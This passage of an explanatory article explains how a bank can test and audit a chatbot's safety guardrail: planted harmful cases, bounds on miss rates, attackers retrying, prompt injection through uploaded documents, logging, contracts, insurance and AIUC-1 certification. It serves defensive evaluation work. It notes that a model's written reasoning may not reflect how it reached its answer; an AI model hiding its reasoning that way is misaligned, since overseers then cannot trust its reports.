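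The Workado case concerned a text classifier, as many guardrails are. Workado advertised its detector as "98 percent" accurate at telling AI writing from human writing. According to the FTC, independent testing found it 53% accurate on general-purpose content. The agency alleged that the company had trained or tuned the underlying model to classify only academic writing. The FTC's final order requires Workado to have reliable evidence for any claim about effectiveness when it makes the claim, and to keep that evidence.

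A guardrail vendor could run into similar trouble by advertising a score measured on one kind of text to customers who will use the product on another. Accuracy is a particularly poor measure for guardrails, because if 100 of a million requests are harmful, a filter that never flags anything is 99.99% accurate.

The FTC has since become less willing to hold AI vendors responsible for what their customers might do. It set aside an earlier order against Rytr, whose writing tool could generate customer reviews (Holland & Knight, 2026). The FTC concluded that its complaint hadn't alleged that the tool was inherently deceptive, or that Rytr knew or should have known that customers would use it illegally. It also said the order unduly burdened AI innovation.

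The agency still pursues vendors for their own false claims. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues* dates the final Workado order to August 2025, after the start of the change in federal AI policy that prompted the Rytr review. In 2026 the FTC settled with Air AI, a startup it had accused of misleading small businesses about how much they could earn and whether they could get refunds. According to CFO Dive, the settlement included an $18 million judgment, but the operators will pay only $50,000 for consumer relief because they and the company couldn't pay the full amount. A firm that buys a product because of a false claim may therefore get very little of its money back, even if the FTC takes up the case.

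## What a firm can check before relying on a guardrail

Suppose a bank wants to put a chatbot on its website and has bought a guardrail to filter it. The chatbot will answer questions about fees, show signed-in customers their balances, read documents they upload and freeze lost cards. The product team would also like it to send payments. The bank can learn a lot about the guardrail before any customer uses the chatbot, starting with which harms the guardrail doesn't screen for.

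### Matching harms to controls

Burt and colleagues suggest asking the technical team which risks the guardrails don't cover. To answer, the bank can list the harms it fears and check each one against the product's documentation.

| Harm | Does the guardrail look for it? | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive or sexual replies | Yes | The guardrail |
| Hidden instructions in an uploaded document | Yes, with some misses | The guardrail, plus tight limits on what the chatbot can do |
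| A customer in crisis over debt | Often, through a self-harm filter | A trained person who takes over the conversation |
| One customer's balance shown to another | Only in part | Access limited to the signed-in customer's records |
| A payment to a thief | No | Leave payments out |
| A wrong fee or interest rate | Only with a grounding check | Figures copied from the bank's rate table, and staff review of samples |
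| Worse service for some groups of customers | No | Regular audits of outcomes |
| No help with a stolen card | No, and a false alarm can cause it | A "freeze my card" button outside the chatbot |

A personal-data filter can detect an account number, but it can't check whether the number belongs to the person asking. The bank's login system can, so the bank should use that system to restrict what the chatbot can access.

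According to Koch, a rule is a good candidate for enforcement while an AI system is running if it is clear, the software can check the relevant action before it happens, and a mistake would be hard to undo. "Show a balance only to the account's owner" fits well, but "Treat customers fairly" doesn't. A firm can also make a rule unnecessary by leaving out a feature. If the chatbot has no payment tool, the bank doesn't need a filter that catches every fraudulent payment.

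### Planting harmful cases

The bank can start its test with a few thousand real questions from its chat records, with names and account numbers removed. Staff who know the bank's products then write harmful cases, such as a caller who claims to be a customer's daughter and wants her mother's balance. They mix these into the real questions and send everything through a copy of the whole system, with the same model, prompt and settings that customers will get. The people who review alerts shouldn't know which cases are planted.

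Running the test again with the guardrail off shows how much harm the guardrail prevents. Suppose the guardrail flags 270 of 300 planted cases, and 12 of the other 30 end in harm. With the guardrail off, 40 of the 300 end in harm. The guardrail prevented 28 harmful outcomes, a 70% reduction. The model would have handled the other 242 flagged cases safely without it.

The bank should also test what happens when the guardrail fails. *Statement 28*, part of an Australian government standard for AI, requires agencies to test safety measures with harmful inputs and by making components fail. The bank can disconnect the guardrail during a test and check that the chatbot stops answering. If the chatbot keeps answering without screening, an ordinary outage will remove the protection without anybody noticing.

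Some privacy rules bar both staff and software from reading live messages. Faulkner and colleagues tried to estimate a guardrail's mistakes under this restriction by replacing each message with a scrambled numerical fingerprint. This improved accuracy by at most three percentage points over trusting every verdict. A bank under such rules has to rely mainly on planted cases, which cover only the attacks its staff thought of.

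### What 300 tests without a miss can prove

If a guardrail misses a share *p* of harmful cases, and the cases are independent, the probability that it misses none of *n* cases is

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

A guardrail with a 1% miss rate has a 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5%, chance of catching all 300 cases, and one with a higher miss rate has a smaller chance. If the bank sees no misses, it can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 1%. With no misses in *n* cases, the upper limit is about 3/*n*, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases. One miss in 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%, and three misses raise it to about 2.6%.

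The limit applies to the whole mix of cases. If the 300 cases cover six harms equally, there are 50 for each, and catching all 50 for one harm shows only that the guardrail's miss rate for that harm is probably below 6%.

A perfect score should also make the bank suspicious. The best filter that Waibl and colleagues tested missed about 5% of plainly worded harmful requests. A filter that good would miss about 15 of 300 similar cases, so if the bank's filter misses none of 300, the bank's test cases were probably too easy.

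Independence means that missing one case doesn't make missing another more likely. Test writers often break this condition by rewording the same few requests. One collection that Waibl and colleagues used has 9,069 prompts, all built from just 11 requests. If a bank builds 300 cases from 10 requests, and the guardrail treats every version of a request alike, the bank has really run only 10 tests. No misses in 10 tests is compatible with a miss rate of up to 26%. For partly related cases, a rough correction is

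effective number of cases = *n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*r*],

where *m* is the number of versions of each request and *r* is how strongly their results are correlated, from 0 to 1. With 30 requests in 10 versions each and a correlation of 0.5, 300 cases are worth about 55, and the upper limit rises to about 5%. The bank can't estimate *r* from a test with no misses, so it's safer to write more requests than more versions.

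The test result is even less reliable against attackers, because they choose their cases and can try again. Even if each attempt had a 1% chance of success and the attacker learned nothing from failures, 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success. Real attackers do learn, especially if the chatbot explains why it blocked a message. Locking an account after five blocked messages would cut the 63% chance to about 5%, if the attacker can't easily open another account. The bank should also hire testers to attack the system freely, and record how many attempts they need to succeed.

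### Setting the threshold

The right threshold depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. Suppose the chatbot gets a million messages a month, of which 100 are harmful. A strict setting catches 95% of the harmful messages and flags 2% of the harmless ones. A lenient setting catches 85% of the harmful messages and flags 0.2% of the harmless ones.

| Setting | Harmful messages missed | False alarms |
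|---|---|---|
| Strict | 5 | About 20,000 |
| Lenient | 15 | About 2,000 |

The strict setting prevents 10 more misses but causes 18,000 more false alarms, so it's worthwhile only if a miss costs more than 1,800 times as much as a false alarm. If a false alarm costs the bank $2 in staff time and annoyed customers, a miss has to cost more than $3,600. A rude reply probably costs less than that, but a leaked account record may well cost more. The bank should set a separate threshold for each harm if the product allows it.

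The result depends heavily on how common harmful messages are. If only 10 in a million were harmful, the break-even cost would rise to $36,000. The bank won't know the true rate before launch, so it should repeat the calculation with several estimates. It can also reduce the cost of false alarms, for instance by passing flagged customers to a human agent instead of refusing to help them.

### Checking that it runs and that somebody answers

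For every request, the log should record the guardrail's version and settings, its verdict, and what the chatbot did next. Each day the bank can compare the number of messages the model answered with the number of verdicts. If the model answered 50,000 messages and the log holds 49,200 verdicts, customers got 800 unscreened answers. Koch points out that proof that a guardrail ran isn't proof of safety, since it may have missed the problem.

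The log also has to cover the chatbot's actions. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that certifies AI agents, made this point in July 2026 to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that had proposed 12 practices for using AI in finance (Financial Institutions News, 2026). AIUC's *Response to Consultation* recommends recording inputs, outputs, tool calls, permissions and human approvals. It advises against relying on the model's written reasoning, which may not match how the model reached its answer.

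Every kind of alert needs a named person to handle it and a deadline. A customer who mentions suicide needs a response within minutes, but a swear word can wait for a weekly review. At a minute each, the strict setting's 20,000 false alarms a month would take 333 hours to review, or about two full-time jobs. If the bank won't hire those two people, it shouldn't choose the strict setting. It can test whether staff meet the deadlines by planting an alert at 3 a.m. on a Sunday and timing the response.

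The bank has to test again whenever something important changes. AIUC's list of such changes includes a new model version, prompt, guardrail, data source, tool or permission, as well as a new group of customers. AIUC's standard gives a 10% change in test performance as an example of a change that needs formal approval. That limit is too loose for a good filter, because a fall in detection from 95% to 86% would stay within it but nearly triple the number of misses.

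To retest the filter, the bank needs a fixed set of cases for comparing versions and a fresh set that nobody has used for tuning. Once engineers adjust the filter until it passes the 300 original cases, a perfect score on those cases no longer supports the 1% limit.

### What to put in the contract

The bank has the most leverage before it signs. It should test the product on cases the vendor hasn't seen, and the contract should forbid the vendor from training on them, because running the test could reveal them to the vendor.

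The contract should also let the bank test the live service whenever it likes, hire outsiders to attack it, and publish the results. Some payment-card scanning vendors forbid publication. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* tell auditors to confirm that contracts state the audit requirements for vendors and that somebody tracks each finding until it is fixed.

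Vendors often update their filters automatically, so the bank needs advance notice and, ideally, the option to keep the old version while it tests the new one. A promise to announce "major" changes isn't enough unless the contract defines "major".

The contract also determines who pays when the guardrail fails. If it caps the vendor's liability at the $100,000 yearly fee, the bank bears at least $1.9 million of a $2 million loss. A vendor confident in its detection rate might accept a higher cap for the harms it advertises protection against. If the vendor refused, the bank would know how much of the risk it was keeping, though the refusal wouldn't prove that the product is bad.

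### What insurers ask, and what they exclude

The bank's insurance may not cover the rest. Many older policies covered AI losses by default because they never mentioned AI. The law firm Fenwick says this "silent AI" coverage is ending. Some insurers now explicitly include AI losses, and others exclude them. Fenwick warns that an exclusion may be hidden in a definition or an application question, and may apply to tools bought from another company. The chatbot's model and its guardrail could both be such tools.

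The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording and is unrelated to the body behind ISO/IEC 42001, has introduced optional exclusions for injuries and damage caused by generative AI. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* reports that about 82% of US property and casualty policies are based on the office's forms. Some insurers, including Berkley, have excluded AI entirely from certain policies. Others sell separate AI coverage. *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs* (Rosanes, 2026) describes one such policy for small firms.

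The bank should ask its broker which policy pays if an AI output causes a customer's loss, and whether an exclusion applies when AI was only part of the cause. Both questions come from Chubb's *Key questions to address with your clients*. Chubb sells insurance, so it gains if clients worry about gaps in coverage, but the bank can check the answers in its own policies.

Insurers ask at renewal where a firm gets its data, how it protects privacy, what records it keeps and whether a person can override the model, according to Risk & Insurance's *AI Risk Is Here*. Law360's *Best Practices For AI Disclosures In Insurance Applications* describes a form on which firms state what share of their revenue comes from AI. The bank could answer all these questions well without knowing its guardrail's miss rate.

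An executive at Noma Security, which sells protection for AI agents, told IT Brew (2025) that insurers will probably want guardrails that screen a system while it runs. Adversa AI, which sells attack testing, argues that a list of controls without test results looks like self-attestation to an insurer. Both companies would profit if insurers agreed, so their statements are weak evidence of what insurers require.

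Insurers also may not yet be able to price a guardrail. *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*, from Insurance Thought Leadership, quotes the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which concluded in June 2026 that current AI evaluations "are not fit" for underwriting because losses happen in deployment, not in controlled tests. Most insurers therefore judge a firm's approval processes and human oversight, so a discount on the bank's premium would be stronger evidence that its paperwork is good than that the guardrail detects well.

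### AIUC-1

AIUC-1, AIUC's standard for AI agents, comes closer to testing what the bank cares about than SOC 2 or ISO/IEC 42001, which cover how a company operates. It requires outside experts to test an agent at least every three months for harmful outputs, invented facts and unauthorized tool calls. If a chatbot issues refunds, for example, a tester would try to make it issue an improper refund.

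The standard is weaker on the guardrail itself. Its July 2026 version requires automated filtering of inputs, but checking the filter's false positives and false negatives is only something a firm "may" do. The published requirements set no minimum detection rate. For catastrophic misuse, such as help with biological weapons, a firm can "implement or document" guardrails, and documenting a guardrail is much easier than building one that works.

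Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* raises a further concern about incentives. AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. The firm seeking certification chooses its auditor and decides which agent to submit. AIUC's founders reply that they would have to pay for losses resulting from lenient certification. The strength of that incentive depends on how many certified agents AIUC insures and how much of the risk it keeps.

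BSI, which sells one of the required audits, advertises in *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* that the certificate helps firms show their agents are "safe, secure, and reliable enough" for real use. AIUC is more careful, disclosing its commercial interest and telling banks that a provider's certificates don't show that the bank's own system is properly set up and controlled. This is good advice, though it also creates demand for the kind of assessment AIUC sells.

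If the chatbot's supplier holds an AIUC-1 certificate, Zeltser recommends asking which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered. The bank should also ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

### What each piece of evidence supports

Once the chatbot has run for a year, the bank might have all the evidence in the table below, listed roughly from the weakest evidence of safety to the strongest.

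| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice | The bank bought a guardrail | Whether anybody turned it on |
| Vendor's SOC 2 report or ISO certificate | An outsider examined how the vendor operates | Whether the filter detects harm |
| Settings record | Certain filters were on, and could block, on that date | How much they miss |
| Vendor's benchmark score | The product caught a share of those test prompts | Results with the bank's customers and settings |
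| AIUC-1 certificate | An auditor checked controls on a named agent | The filter's miss rate, and any agent or setup outside the audit |
| Log with a verdict for every request | The guardrail ran each time | Whether the verdicts were right |
| Timed alert drills | Staff respond to the alerts they get | Harms that never raise an alert |
| No misses in 300 independent planted cases | The miss rate for similar cases is probably below 1% | New kinds of attack, and later versions |
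| Results from testers who attack freely | How much effort those testers needed to get through | What more skilled or patient attackers could do |
| Planted cases run with and without the guardrail | The guardrail prevents some harm in tests | How often such cases occur in real use |
| Falling incident rate | Customers reported, or staff found, fewer problems per message | Whether the guardrail caused the fall |
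| Fewer incidents among customers randomly given the guardrail than among those without it | The guardrail reduces those incidents | Rare harms, and harms nobody detects |
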